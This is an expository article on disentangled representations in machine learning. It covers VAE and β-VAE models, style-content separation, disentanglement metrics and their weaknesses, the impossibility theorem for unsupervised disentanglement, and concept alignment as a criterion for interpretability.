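# Disentangled Representations, Interpretability, and the Separation of Style from Content

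## Representations, factors of variation and the questions they raise

A disentangled representation is an internal code of a machine-learning model that stores each way the data can vary in a separate part. For pictures of faces, one number in the code might represent the direction of the light and another the width of the smile, so that changing one doesn't affect the other. The idea belongs to representation learning, the part of machine learning that studies how models turn raw inputs, such as pixels or words, into a form that is easier to work with. Researchers have hoped that disentanglement would help models apply what they learned on old tasks to new ones, and make their internal codes readable to people. Separating style from content is a coarser version of the same project that needs only two parts, one for what an image or a sentence conveys and one for how it conveys it.

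The *dSprites* dataset (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) illustrates most of the basic ideas. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows a white shape on a black background. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart, and it comes in 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical ones. The dataset contains every combination exactly once, which makes 737,280 images. Shape, size, rotation and the two coordinates of position are its generative factors, the properties of the world that help to produce the data. In this case the world is a drawing program, so anyone can look up the true factors behind any image, which is almost never possible with photographs. Matthey and colleagues built the dataset as a "unit test" of disentangling, and researchers still use it that way, for instance in *From Core to Detail* (2026).

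### From picture to code and back

A computer stores each of these pictures as a list of 4,096 numbers, one per pixel, although five facts are enough to redraw the picture. An encoder is a neural network that takes this long list and returns a short one, often of ten numbers for dSprites. The short list is the representation, and each number in it is a latent. A decoder is a network that takes the latents and returns a picture.

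An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together so that the output picture resembles the input picture. The remaining difference between the two is the reconstruction error. Training needs no labels because the input is also the target. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) point out in their survey of the field, *Representation Learning*, that a network that simply copies its input has no reconstruction error but has learned nothing. The classical way to prevent this is to make the code too short to hold a copy of the input.

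Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE) in 2013. It adds noise to the code and penalises the information the code carries. For each latent, the encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives z = μ + σε, where ε is fresh random noise. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows as the latents depart from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) compares each latent to a noisy communication channel. If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every picture, the penalty is zero and the latent carries no information. To transmit information, the encoder has to move the means apart or shrink the spread, and either change increases the penalty. The noise also means that the decoder will sometimes reconstruct a picture with a neighbouring code instead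 of the right one. The arrangement with the lowest total loss therefore gives similar pictures neighbouring codes, because confusing them adds little reconstruction error.

*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) multiplies this penalty by an adjustable number, β. Setting β = 1 gives an ordinary VAE. Larger values constrain the code more, which tends to blur the reconstructions and, up to a point, to sort the factors into separate latents.

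### What a tangled code looks like

Suppose a code has to record only the horizontal position and the size of the white heart. A disentangled code could store position in one latent and size in the other. An entangled code could store their sum in one latent and their difference in the other. With position 3 and size 1, the disentangled code is (3, 1) and the entangled one is (4, 2). If the heart moves to position 5, the disentangled code becomes (5, 1), while both numbers in the entangled code change, giving (6, 4). The entangled code still contains all the information, since half the sum of its latents gives the position and half their difference gives the size. A decoder can learn that arithmetic and draw the heart equally well from either code. Entanglement is a problem only for someone who wants to know what a single latent stands for.

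The usual way to find out is a latent traversal. A researcher encodes one picture, varies one latent in steps over a range (commonly −3 to 3) while holding the others fixed, and lays the decoded pictures side by side. With the disentangled code above, one row shows the heart sliding to the right and the other shows it growing. With the entangled code, the heart slides and grows in one row, and slides and shrinks in the other.

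Burgess and colleagues ran the comparison on a dataset even simpler than dSprites, in which a blurred white spot varies only in position. A VAE with β = 150 used two latents for the two coordinates, and small steps along either latent moved the spot a little. The ordinary VAE spread the same two coordinates over four latents. Its traversals were smooth in most places, but at certain values the spot jumped, and near those values the decoder sometimes produced two spots.

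On the dSprites images, Higgins and colleagues found that a VAE with β = 4 encoded horizontal position, vertical position and size in one latent each, and rotation in two, which behaved roughly like the sine and cosine of the angle. This still counts as disentangled in the sense used here, which requires each latent to carry information about at most one generative factor but lets a factor occupy several latents. In the ordinary VAE, every latent but one mixed at least two factors. The β = 4 model did not have the same success with shape. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) reported a similar result when comparing β-VAE with a new method. Both methods captured position and size but struggled with rotation, and neither captured shape reliably. Kim and Mnih attributed the trouble with shape partly to using continuous latents for a property that has only three values.

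Another part of the explanation may be what counts as an error. Burgess and colleagues gave a simplified model the true factors and gradually increased how much information it could encode, to see which factors it encoded first. At 3.1 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits), the reconstructions showed only where the shape was. Size had appeared by 7.3 nats, the identity of the shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Position comes first because drawing a shape a few pixels out of place gets many pixels wrong, whereas an ellipse drawn where a heart should be still covers much of the heart. A person describing the picture would probably begin with "a heart". A person's human concepts, meaning the properties that person picks out and can name, may differ from the factors in a model's code or have a different order of importance.

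Rotation shows another mismatch, this time between the factors and the images. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, while a heart needs a full turn. The drawing program records the full angle, but a viewer can't recover it from an image of a square or an ellipse. A model that fails to encode the full angle for those shapes has missed a true generative factor, even though the missing information isn't visible in the image.

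### Style and content in handwritten digits

The standard example of style and content is MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. A 7 remains a 7 whether it leans or stands upright and whether the pen was thick or thin, so informally the digit is the content, and slant and thickness are the style. Kingma, Mohamed and colleagues (2014), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, showed that a model could separate the two. When they fixed the digit label and varied the latent variables, the model generated the same digit in many handwriting styles, and when they did the reverse, it generated different digits in one style.

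Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, achieved something similar without the labels that model had. They used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator (in effect a decoder) learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, and they added a reward for images from which the code could be recovered. The code had one categorical variable with ten values and two continuous variables. After training, the categorical variable mostly changed the digit, and matching each of its values to a digit classified MNIST images with an error of 5%. One continuous variable controlled the digit's slant and the other its width. However, the generator also altered thickness and stroke when the slant changed, to keep the digits looking natural, and Chen and colleagues chose ten values for the categorical variable because they knew that there are ten digits.

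*Adversarial Autoencoders* (Makhzani, Shlens and colleagues, 2015) shows more plainly how much depends on such decisions. Its decoder receives the digit label directly, so the latents need to hold only what the label leaves out, which the researchers call style. On MNIST, this is handwriting. In photographs of house numbers, the label names only the central digit, but neighbouring digits often appear at the edges. These ended up in the style code because the label omits them, though hardly anyone would call them style. More recently, *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) kept digit identity as the content of MNIST images but took the colour of the digit or the background as the style. In each case, the researchers set the boundary between content and style through what they labelled or chose to vary.

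### Where the hope of readable codes came from

Kim and Mnih trace attempts at disentangling without labels back to 1992, but the modern programme took shape about twenty years later. Its founding argument, from Bengio and colleagues, started from how light sources, object shapes and surface materials interact in an image. A shadow, for example, can look like the edge of an object that is not there. A common response was to build invariant features, which ignore whatever is irrelevant to the task, but one seldom knows in advance what will be relevant. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (Desjardins, Courville and Bengio, 2012) gives the example of faces, where a person's identity is irrelevant to recognising expressions but essential to recognising people. Bengio and colleagues concluded that it is safer to separate as many factors as possible and discard as little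 information as is practical. They expected this to make representations more robust and reusable, and their argument had little to do with making them understandable to people. They also admitted that they did not know how to turn the goal into a training objective.

The following year, Bengio (2013) wrote in *Deep Learning of Representations* that identifying and separating the underlying factors would almost solve the learning problem, and asked what these factors are. By 2016, interpretability had become a prominent goal. Chen and colleagues put "interpretable" in their title, and Higgins and colleagues presented β-VAE as a way to discover interpretable codes automatically. Treating separated factors as interpretable assumes that the generative factors are themselves interpretable, as Higgins and colleagues state explicitly when they define their score. This assumption is harmless for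 simple shapes such as hearts and squares. Higgins and colleagues add that nothing guarantees that latents will match factors people find intuitive, although in their experiments they very often did.

*Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) acknowledges that generative models of this kind have not consistently fulfilled their original promise of producing representations that help with later tasks. It still describes disentangled representations as interpretable because each component corresponds to a distinct property of the data.

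### Three questions

Whether disentangling makes a model more interpretable may depend on the person as well as the representation, since interpretability here means how far a given person can understand a representation well enough to predict and use it. Whitney (2016), in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, distinguishes disentanglement from interpretability. In a video of a room, a latent for whether the lights are on is both disentangled and easy to interpret. For share prices, Whitney suggests, the most independent latent might combine public opinion, consumer confidence and the odds of an interest rate rise, but people would find three separate numbers easier to understand.

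It is unclear what divides style from content. In MNIST, the digit seems obviously to be the content and the handwriting the style, but the division is harder to justify when the style is colour, or when the style code includes a neighbouring digit. Either some principle separates the two, or "style" is a name for whatever a researcher has decided to let vary.

The question of whether human judges have the last word on a good separation combines two tasks. People choose which properties a code ought to separate, and they judge from a trained model's output whether the separation succeeded. Matthey and colleagues chose properties when they wrote down the factors of dSprites, as did Chen and colleagues when they gave their switch ten settings. Higgins and colleagues propose judging the output, by inspecting traversals, as a way to set β when there are no labels. They report that on the 2D shapes,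 visual inspection and their score led to nearly the same values. *Commutator-Induced Uncertainty in VAEs* (2026) still uses side-by-side traversals of celebrity photographs, along with numerical scores, to argue that its model changes a person's hair while preserving the face.

Kim and Mnih object to human rating because a fair comparison would require inspecting traversals for many images, training runs and points in training. They call a human in the loop "too time-consuming and subjective". They concede that there was no other viable option for data without known factors, and *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) still describes evaluation on such data as a significant challenge. Where the factors are known, they prefer a computed score. But a score on dSprites compares the code with a list of factors that people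 drew up. If Matthey and colleagues had described position by distance and direction from the centre, instead of by horizontal and vertical coordinates, every image could have stayed the same, but a code that now scores well would have scored badly. Automatic scoring removes the raters, but people still choose the factors it measures against. Kim and Mnih themselves warn that human labels can be inconsistent and can leave out factors that people find hard to identify.

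## How disentanglement is defined and scored, and why data alone do not fix the factors

Scoring a code on dSprites requires both a list of factors and a definition of a good match between latents and factors. Researchers have used "disentangled" for three different properties. The latents may be statistically independent, so that knowing one doesn't help predict another. Each latent may carry information about only one factor, which is disentanglement in the strict sense. Or each factor may be encoded in only one latent, which is called completeness. A code can have any of these properties without the others.

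### Independent, disentangled, complete

Independence describes how the latents relate to each other, not how they relate to the factors. In *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, Do and Tran (2019) point out that ten latents filled with random noise are perfectly independent but carry no information. Latents can also describe the data accurately and still be dependent. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) give the example of fruit photographs in *Measuring Disentanglement*. Type and colour are different concepts, but colour depends statistically on type. If one latent accurately tracks type and another tracks colour, the two will be correlated, and a training method that forces them to be independent must make at least one less accurate. Do and Tran see the same difficulty in photographs of men, where beards and short hair tend to occur together. They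 recommend isolating such factors and learning them one at a time.

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) illustrates the difference between disentanglement and completeness with a small dataset of rectangles. A code that stores the length, the square of the length, the width and the cube of the width is disentangled, because no latent mixes the two factors, but it is incomplete, because each factor occupies two latents. A code that stores both length and width in a single latent is complete, because neither factor is spread over several latents, but it is not disentangled.

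Carbonneau and colleagues argue that disentanglement, which they call modularity, matters more in practice than completeness. An angle stored as one number jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, while its sine and cosine change smoothly, so two latents represent it better than one. A speaker's identity depends on pitch, speech rate and many other attributes that even speech experts can't fully list, so it would be odd to penalise a model for storing it in several latents.

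### Scores from an importance matrix

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, defined numerical scores for disentanglement and completeness so that researchers would no longer have to judge codes by eye. Their method requires data with known factors. Researchers train a regressor, a model that predicts numerical values, to predict each factor from the latents, then measure how much it relies on each latent. The results form an importance matrix R, in which Rᵢⱼ is the importance of latent i for predicting factor j.

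To score latent i, one divides its row of the matrix by the row's total, which gives shares Pᵢⱼ that add up to 1. With K factors, the disentanglement of the latent is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

The sum is the negative entropy of the shares, and entropy measures how even the shares are. Dᵢ is therefore 1 when one factor has the whole share, which makes the entropy 0, and 0 when all K factors have equal shares, which makes the entropy to base K equal to 1. The score for the whole code is the average of the Dᵢ weighted by each latent's total importance, so unused latents have almost no effect.

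Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns, dividing the column for factor j by its total and taking logarithms to the base of the number of latents. A third measure, informativeness, is the regressor's error in predicting the factors.

Suppose each of two latents has an importance of 0.9 for its own factor and 0.1 for the other's. The entropy of each row is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47, so the disentanglement score is about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. The columns contain the same numbers as the rows, so completeness is also about 0.53. Shifting a tenth of each latent's importance to the other factor lowers the score by nearly half, because entropy rises steeply as soon as the shares move away from 1 and 0.

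Suppose a regressor predicts two factors from three latents. It uses two latents equally for the first factor and only the third latent for the second. Each latent is used for only one factor, so disentanglement is 1. The first factor has shares of ½, ½ and 0 across the latents. The entropy of these shares to base 3 is log₃ 2, about 0.63, so the factor's completeness is about 0.37.

The mutual information gap (MIG), which Ricky Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, scores disentanglement without a regressor. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor, MIG takes the mutual information between the factor and its most informative latent, subtracts that of the second most informative latent, and divides the difference by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over all factors. It reaches 1 when, for every factor, one latent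 determines the value and no other latent contains information about it.

The white heart's position and size show how the three scores can differ from one another. In this example, each factor takes ten equally likely values from 0 to 9, and the regressor relies equally on equally useful latents. All four codes below fully preserve both factors.

| Code | Latents for position 3, size 1 | Disentanglement | Completeness | MIG |
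|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per latent | 3, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum and difference | 4, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position stored twice | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Both packed into one latent | 31, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The packed code stores everything in one latent, with position as the tens digit and size as the units digit, and it gets a perfect MIG score. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) made a large comparison of scores in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* and concluded that MIG measures completeness and does not penalise a latent that captures several factors. Sepliarskaia and colleagues found that MIG was the only one of five common scores that is always high for good codes and low for bad ones, but here "good" meant complete, so the packed code passes their test. Do and Tran noticed this problem and proposed a variant of MIG that lowers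 the score for any other information in the best latent.

The importances depend on the regressor as well as on the code. Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 pictures of a teapot, varying five factors: two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue. With a lasso, a linear regressor that pushes small weights to zero, the ordinary VAE scored 0.67 for disentanglement and a β-VAE scored 0.66. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can fit nonlinear relations, the same two codes scored 0.86 and 0.90. Carbonneau and colleagues found that the lasso also misjudges completeness. When a code contains two copies of every factor, the lasso uses only one copy, so completeness is a perfect 1. With the random forest, the same code scored 0.7.

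### Disagreement and false alarms

Locatello and colleagues show traversals of two models trained on 3D Shapes, a dataset of rendered rooms that each contain one coloured object. The models look about equally disentangled, with the second arguably a little better. The first model has the higher MIG (0.66 against 0.33), but the second has the higher Eastwood and Williams disentanglement score (0.94 against 0.77). Choosing between the models would therefore depend on which score was used.

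A more recent case is *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), which reports five scores for one ordinary VAE on the same dataset. They range from 0.035 for MIG to 0.766 for Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE score. This spread is weak evidence that the scores disagree, because they do not share a scale and some stay well above zero even for a random code. Comparing how the scores rank different codes is a fairer test. Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of β and code length on each of two datasets, then ranked the resulting codes by each score. Many of the rankings agreed only weakly and some ran in opposite directions, even among scores meant to measure the same property. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) says the field still lacks a standard measure and reports three scores.

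Some entangled codes also score very well. The FactorVAE score is computed by holding one factor fixed while the others vary, noting which latent varies least, and checking how reliably that latent identifies the fixed factor. Sepliarskaia and colleagues built a code in which every latent is a weighted sum of all three factors, with weights between 0.4 and 0.6. Each latent gives a different factor slightly more weight relative to the rest, which is enough to make it vary least when that factor is held fixed, so the code received a perfect score of 1.

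The score introduced with β-VAE works in a similar way, except that a classifier uses all the latents together, and it has the same weakness. Carbonneau and colleagues tested it on a code in which every latent was an equal mixture of two factors. It also gave a perfect result, because each factor still leaves a recognisable pattern across a pair of latents.

The disentanglement score can be misleadingly high or low. Sepliarskaia and colleagues describe a code with two latents, one that captures a factor perfectly and one that contains hardly anything useful. The code scores 0.957 because latents are weighted by importance, so the first one dominates. They also describe a code with eleven latents and eleven factors, in which each latent has a share of 0.8 for its own factor and 0.02 for each of the other ten. This code scores only 0.6, which they consider an error because each latent clearly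 has one main factor. Someone who cares about the small shares for other factors might prefer the lower score.

The most systematic tests come from Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, who constructed codes by formula so that any strange result had to come from the score and not from training. They concentrated on the disentanglement score and two others common in work on identifiability, the guarantee that learning recovers the true factors. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with one latent and averages the correlations. R² is the share of variation in the factors that a regressor can predict from the whole code. All three failed in at least one common setting:

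- When the true factors were strongly correlated with one another, MCC approached 1 for an entangled code.
- When the code dropped nine of ten independent factors, MCC stayed at 1, since it counts only the pairs it can form.
- When an entangled code had ten times as many latents as factors, its disentanglement score was about 0.80, up from about 0.42 with one and a half times as many.
- When the code was random noise with half as many latents as there were samples, MCC was 0.83.

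The noise result matters for large models because a language model may have 4,096 latents at the point a researcher examines, and with a few hundred labelled samples an MCC near 1 could arise by chance. R² performed best in these tests, but it gives a perfect score to a code whose latents are sums and differences of the factors, because it measures whether the factors can be recovered, not how the latents divide them up.

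### The impossibility theorem

All of these scores require the true factors, which a model learning from unlabelled pictures doesn't have. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that, without further assumptions, the pictures alone are not enough to determine them.

The simplest case has two factors, z₁ and z₂, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve in the VAE's penalty. They might be the position and size of the heart, measured from their averages. Now define two new variables:

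y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and y₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

On a graph, this turns the axes by 45 degrees. The probability density of a pair (z₁, z₂) is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the centre. Turning the axes does not change that distance, since y₁² + y₂² = z₁² + z₂². The new variables therefore have the same distribution as the old ones. They are still independent and standard normal, but each mixes position and size equally, like the sum and difference code.

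Suppose that a decoder g draws the picture from z₁ and z₂. Another decoder could take y₁ and y₂, rotate them back to z₁ and z₂, and then apply g. The two decoders produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so collecting more pictures does not help to identify the true factors. Yet an encoder that recovers z₁ and z₂ is perfectly disentangled if those are the true factors, and thoroughly entangled if y₁ and y₂ are. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a shorter paper for practitioners, that even unlimited data would not determine which factors are the true ones.

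The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a probability density. Infinitely many invertible functions f leave the distribution of the factors unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j). One can construct such a function by stretching each factor until it follows a standard normal distribution, rotating, and then reversing the stretching. The rotation preserves the distribution because independent standard normal variables are symmetrical under rotation, so the original factors don't need that symmetry.

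If a model allows only linear mixtures, which rules out the stretching, it can recover independent factors from unlabelled data, up to their order and scale, provided that at most one of them is normal. This is linear independent component analysis (ICA), whose central identifiability result dates from 1994. For example, two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. A 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond, and at each tip one coordinate is at its extreme while the other has to be zero. The rotated variables are therefore no longer independent, and a learner can detect that. To hide the mixing, f has to bend the diamond back into a square, which no linear function can do. The theorem, by contrast, concerns models flexible enough to include this bending.

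Eastwood and Williams concede that disentanglement and completeness scores are not valid when the factors can be recovered only up to a rotation, because the scores then depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Carbonneau and colleagues argue that rotating a perfect code still keeps the factors independent, and that a better score would correct for the rotation. But finding the right correction requires the true factors, which, as Eastwood and Williams note, a model in actual use does not have.

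### More than 12,000 models

The theorem covers arbitrary data and arbitrary models, but real pictures have structure, and real training methods favour some solutions over others, a preference known as an inductive bias. Locatello and colleagues therefore also tested whether the methods of the time had biases that happened to suit the data. They tested six variants of the VAE, including β-VAE and FactorVAE, each with six settings for the strength of its penalty. They trained every combination from 50 random starting points on seven datasets, including dSprites, 3D Shapes and images of toys and cars. All the models had ten latents and the same network architecture, and they computed six scores for each model.

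No method was consistently better than the others. On average, method alone explained 37% of the variation in scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The random starting point accounted for the rest, and it often let a run with a poor setting outscore a run with a good one.

To see whether good runs could be recognised without labels, the team compared the scores with quantities such as the reconstruction error, but found no pattern clear enough to use. They also tried choosing a setting on one dataset and applying it to another. When the dataset and score stayed the same and only the random start changed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time. Ties counted as successes, so choosing at random would reach at least 50%. On a different dataset the figure fell to 59.3%, and with a different score as well it was 54.9%. The extended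 version of the study, with more than 14,000 models and an eighth dataset of photographs of a robotic arm, put the last figure at 52.7%.

The methods also did not fully achieve the independence they were designed to produce. They penalise dependence among the noisy latents that go to the decoder, and those latents did become less correlated as the penalty grew. But researchers normally use the means, before noise is added, as the representation, and for most of the methods the means became more correlated.

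The study also tested a promised benefit of disentangled codes, that they make later tasks easier to learn. If they do, a classifier trained on 100 examples should come closer to the accuracy it reaches with 10,000. Locatello and colleagues did not find that higher disentanglement scores reliably had this effect. They advise caution about this negative result because few of their models were well disentangled. They also did not test whether the codes were easier for people to interpret. The figures come from 2019 VAEs with a fixed range of settings and may not hold for later methods. The theorem still applies to any method that learns from unlabelled data and makes no assumptions about how the data arose.

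### Who or what picks the factors

The theorem shows that unlabelled data are compatible with many different sets of factors when the factors are independent and the models are unrestricted. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove one. Something other than the data therefore has to select one set, but the theorem gives no reason to think that only people can do this.

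Joshi and colleagues list several kinds of assumption under which researchers have proved that learning recovers the factors. Restricting the model to linear mixtures is an example of an assumption about model structure. The VAE's structure has a weaker effect, which Carbonneau and colleagues describe as indirectly encouraging the latents to line up with the factors without guaranteeing it.

Paired data can also supply the missing information. Suppose a learner receives pairs of pictures that differ in only one factor. When the heart moves, one latent changes in the code (z₁, z₂), but both change in the rotated code (y₁, y₂). A learner that selects for codes in which few latents change can reject the rotated code without a definition of "position". Neighbouring video frames sometimes provide such pairs. Interventions, on which causal definitions of disentanglement rest, produce them deliberately,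 for instance when a robot pushes an object and leaves everything else in place. Labels can supply the missing information too, but unlike the other sources, they require a person to name the factors.

People often control the result through their choice of model, pairs and interventions. A dataset of pairs that differ only in position, for instance, contains a human decision about position. But people can also choose a kind of evidence without choosing the result. Someone who films a street doesn't decide which properties of the scene vary separately.

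A better argument for a human role has little to do with the theorem. The appropriate level of description depends on the task and cannot be determined from the representation alone. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities, temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A code with all four quantities is correct, and so is a code with only temperature and current.

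This choice of factors affects the scores in the same way as the two descriptions of position in dSprites. A latent that tracks voltage carries one factor if voltage is on the list of factors, and mixes two if the list contains only temperature and current. Sepliarskaia and colleagues avoid the problem by declaring that the factors are given and fixed. In cases like these, a person's purposes help determine what counts as disentangled, although the person is choosing among descriptions that the physics or geometry allows.

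### Latents and neurons

If the choice of axes were wholly arbitrary, two systems that learned about the same objects separately would have no particular reason to arrive at the same axes. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) compared two such systems for faces in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*. They used recordings from 159 neurons in area AM, a face-responsive part of the macaque brain, made while two monkeys looked at 2,100 photographs. They trained β-VAEs on the same faces without labels, then tried to predict each neuron's activity from the latents. Their alignment score works like completeness with neurons in place of factors, so it is high when a single latent is enough to predict a neuron's activity.

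The β-VAEs aligned with the neurons better than every alternative the team tried, including ordinary VAEs, ICA, a deep network trained to recognise faces, and a largely handcrafted model of face perception that had been the best account of these neurons. The alignment was about as high as that between a small random subset of the neurons and the whole population. Across 400 β-VAEs, alignment had a correlation of 0.96 with a label-free estimate of how disentangled each model was.

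The most relevant test replaced the real neurons with artificial ones, each a random weighted mixture of the real ones. Alignment with the latents fell almost to the level of a random baseline, whereas it should not have fallen if the axes did not matter. The β-VAE and the monkeys' visual system apparently represented faces along similar axes, even though neither had been given the properties to separate.

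This is evidence that some factors are not arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they are the true causes of how faces vary. The model and the brain may share a bias. A preference for the directions in which faces vary most can't be the whole explanation, because principal component analysis picks out those directions and aligned less well. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that their models found only some of the dimensions needed to describe a face, and they used frontal, evenly lit, centred photographs. Soulos and Isik (2024) extended the approach to people in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*. Latents from a disentangled model predicted activity in human brain scans well, although each point in such a scan pools many neurons and can't show what any single neuron encodes.

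Soulos and Isik report that human raters could interpret most of their model's latents. Raters in the macaque study had more trouble. For each of 11 latents, 300 people saw how a face changed as the latent varied and chose a label from 17 options, including "none of the above". On average, 32.1% agreed on the most popular label, against 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 70.5% for the clearest latent to 10.9% for the least clear, so people could not agree on a name for at least one latent, even though the model's latents matched single neurons.

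## What interpretability requires beyond disentanglement

The definition of disentanglement relates a code to the factors behind the data but does not mention a person interpreting the code. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) treats interpretability as a machine's ability to communicate with a specific person. A code is interpretable to that person if they can transfer names from their own vocabulary to the latents and the names keep their meaning.

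The motivation is that common explanations can be ambiguous. Suppose a model labels a photograph of a red sports car "positive", and a researcher highlights the pixels that contributed most to the decision. Because the same pixels show the car, its color and its sportiness, the researcher can't tell which property mattered or how the model would treat a red bicycle. An explanation that used the word "red" would resolve the ambiguity, but only if the model's concept of red matched the reader's.

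### Two observers of one picture

In the framework, generative factors G cause an input X, such as a picture. A machine turns X into a representation M, and a person turns X into H, a set of values for their own concepts, such as colour and shape. Names belong to H because the person can already identify and talk about these properties. The question is whether the person can also apply the names to M.

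H and G can differ for several reasons. Different wavelengths of light produce different images, but a colour-blind observer can't tell some of those wavelengths apart. A latent that tracks the difference would be perfectly disentangled, yet its value would change between two pictures that look the same to this observer. A ripe apple's colour comes from biological processes that most people know nothing about, but the concept they use is redness. Concepts also vary with expertise. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" (within the layer of cells that lines a surface of the body) to understand a diagnosis, but the word means nothing to most patients, so a latent that tracks it can be interpretable to the doctor and not to the patient.

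Marconato and colleagues describe name transfer as an exercise in which a person has one knob for each of their concepts and a display of the machine's latents. The person turns the knob for size and watches the display. If one latent rises steadily as size increases and the others stay still, the person can label that latent "size".

Intervening on a variable means setting it regardless of its usual causes, which is more informative than observing ordinary data. In photographs of fruit, the latents for type and colour tend to vary together, but painting a banana red would show which of the two responds to colour.

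### Disentanglement as a causal test

The framework uses a definition of disentanglement from Suter and colleagues (2019) that works in the same way. One fixes a factor, forces the others to take new values, and checks whether the latent moves. For a factor Gᵢ and a latent Mⱼ, the test compares two distributions of the latent:

p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ = gᵢ)) and p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ = gᵢ, G₋ᵢ = g₋ᵢ))

Here "do" marks a value set by intervention, and G₋ᵢ stands for all the factors except Gᵢ. In the first distribution the other factors vary as usual, and in the second intervention sets them too. The distance between the distributions measures how much the other factors can still change the latent. The final quantity is the largest distance over all settings of the other factors, averaged over the values of Gᵢ. The representation is disentangled if, for every latent, this quantity is zero for at least one factor.

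The code that stores the sum and difference of a heart's position and size fails this test, because fixing either factor still lets the other change the sum. In the code that stores position and size separately, fixing the position fixes the first latent.

The interventions break correlations in the data, so a code is not penalised for them. Accurate latents for fruit type and colour can both pass, even though they are statistically dependent. However, the test requires the ability to intervene, which is easy with a drawing program but rarely possible with a collection of photographs.

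### The two conditions of concept alignment

Concept alignment requires that each latent the person is supposed to read has the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ)

where π(j) is the concept assigned to latent j, Nⱼ is independent random noise, and μⱼ is the map from the concept to the latent. The definition starts with the simple case in which some of the generative factors are also concepts of the person. To apply it to someone whose concepts differ from the factors, one replaces G with H.

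The first condition rules out mixing concepts within a latent, so a latent may change only when the value of its assigned concept changes. Every concept must also have at least one latent. Several latents may represent the same concept, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings both record temperature, because a person can trace each latent back to that concept.

The second condition is that μⱼ must be monotonic on average over the noise, so the average value of the latent must always rise or always fall as the concept increases. This allows the latent to be rescaled, reversed or stretched unevenly, and the person can still tell more of the concept from less.

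Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement is equivalent to the no-mixing condition. The proof is short in one direction. If a latent depends only on size and noise, then changing the other factors while size is fixed doesn't change the latent's distribution, so it passes the causal test.

For the other direction, suppose that a latent passes the test but depends on both position and size. Since it passes, fixing one of these factors, say size, must make the latent's distribution the same at every setting of position as when position varies. Position then makes no difference, so the latent depends on size alone, which contradicts the assumption.

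The argument doesn't depend on the order of the values, so a disentangled code need not be monotonic. The argument also doesn't show that every concept has a latent. A code that leaves out size can pass the causal test, even though the person then has no latent to label "size".

### A size latent in the wrong order

The hearts in dSprites come in six sizes. Here are two possible latents that depend on size and nothing else:

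| Size of the heart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
| Latent B | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Both are disentangled, since size alone determines the latent. Both also preserve all the information about size, because no two sizes share a latent value. MIG is the same for both, and so is the entropy-based disentanglement score if its regressor is flexible enough to learn the table.

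A person can name latent A after adjusting it a few times. It always rises as the heart grows, though not in equal steps, so they know that raising it further will enlarge the heart. Latent B takes the values 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3 as the heart grows, so raising it from 3 to 4 changes the largest heart to the smallest. A person could memorise these six values, but no finite table would cover sizes that varied continuously. Only latent A meets both conditions of alignment.

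A VAE is unlikely to produce latent B, because its noise tends to make similar pictures have neighbouring codes. This tendency comes from the training method, not from disentanglement.

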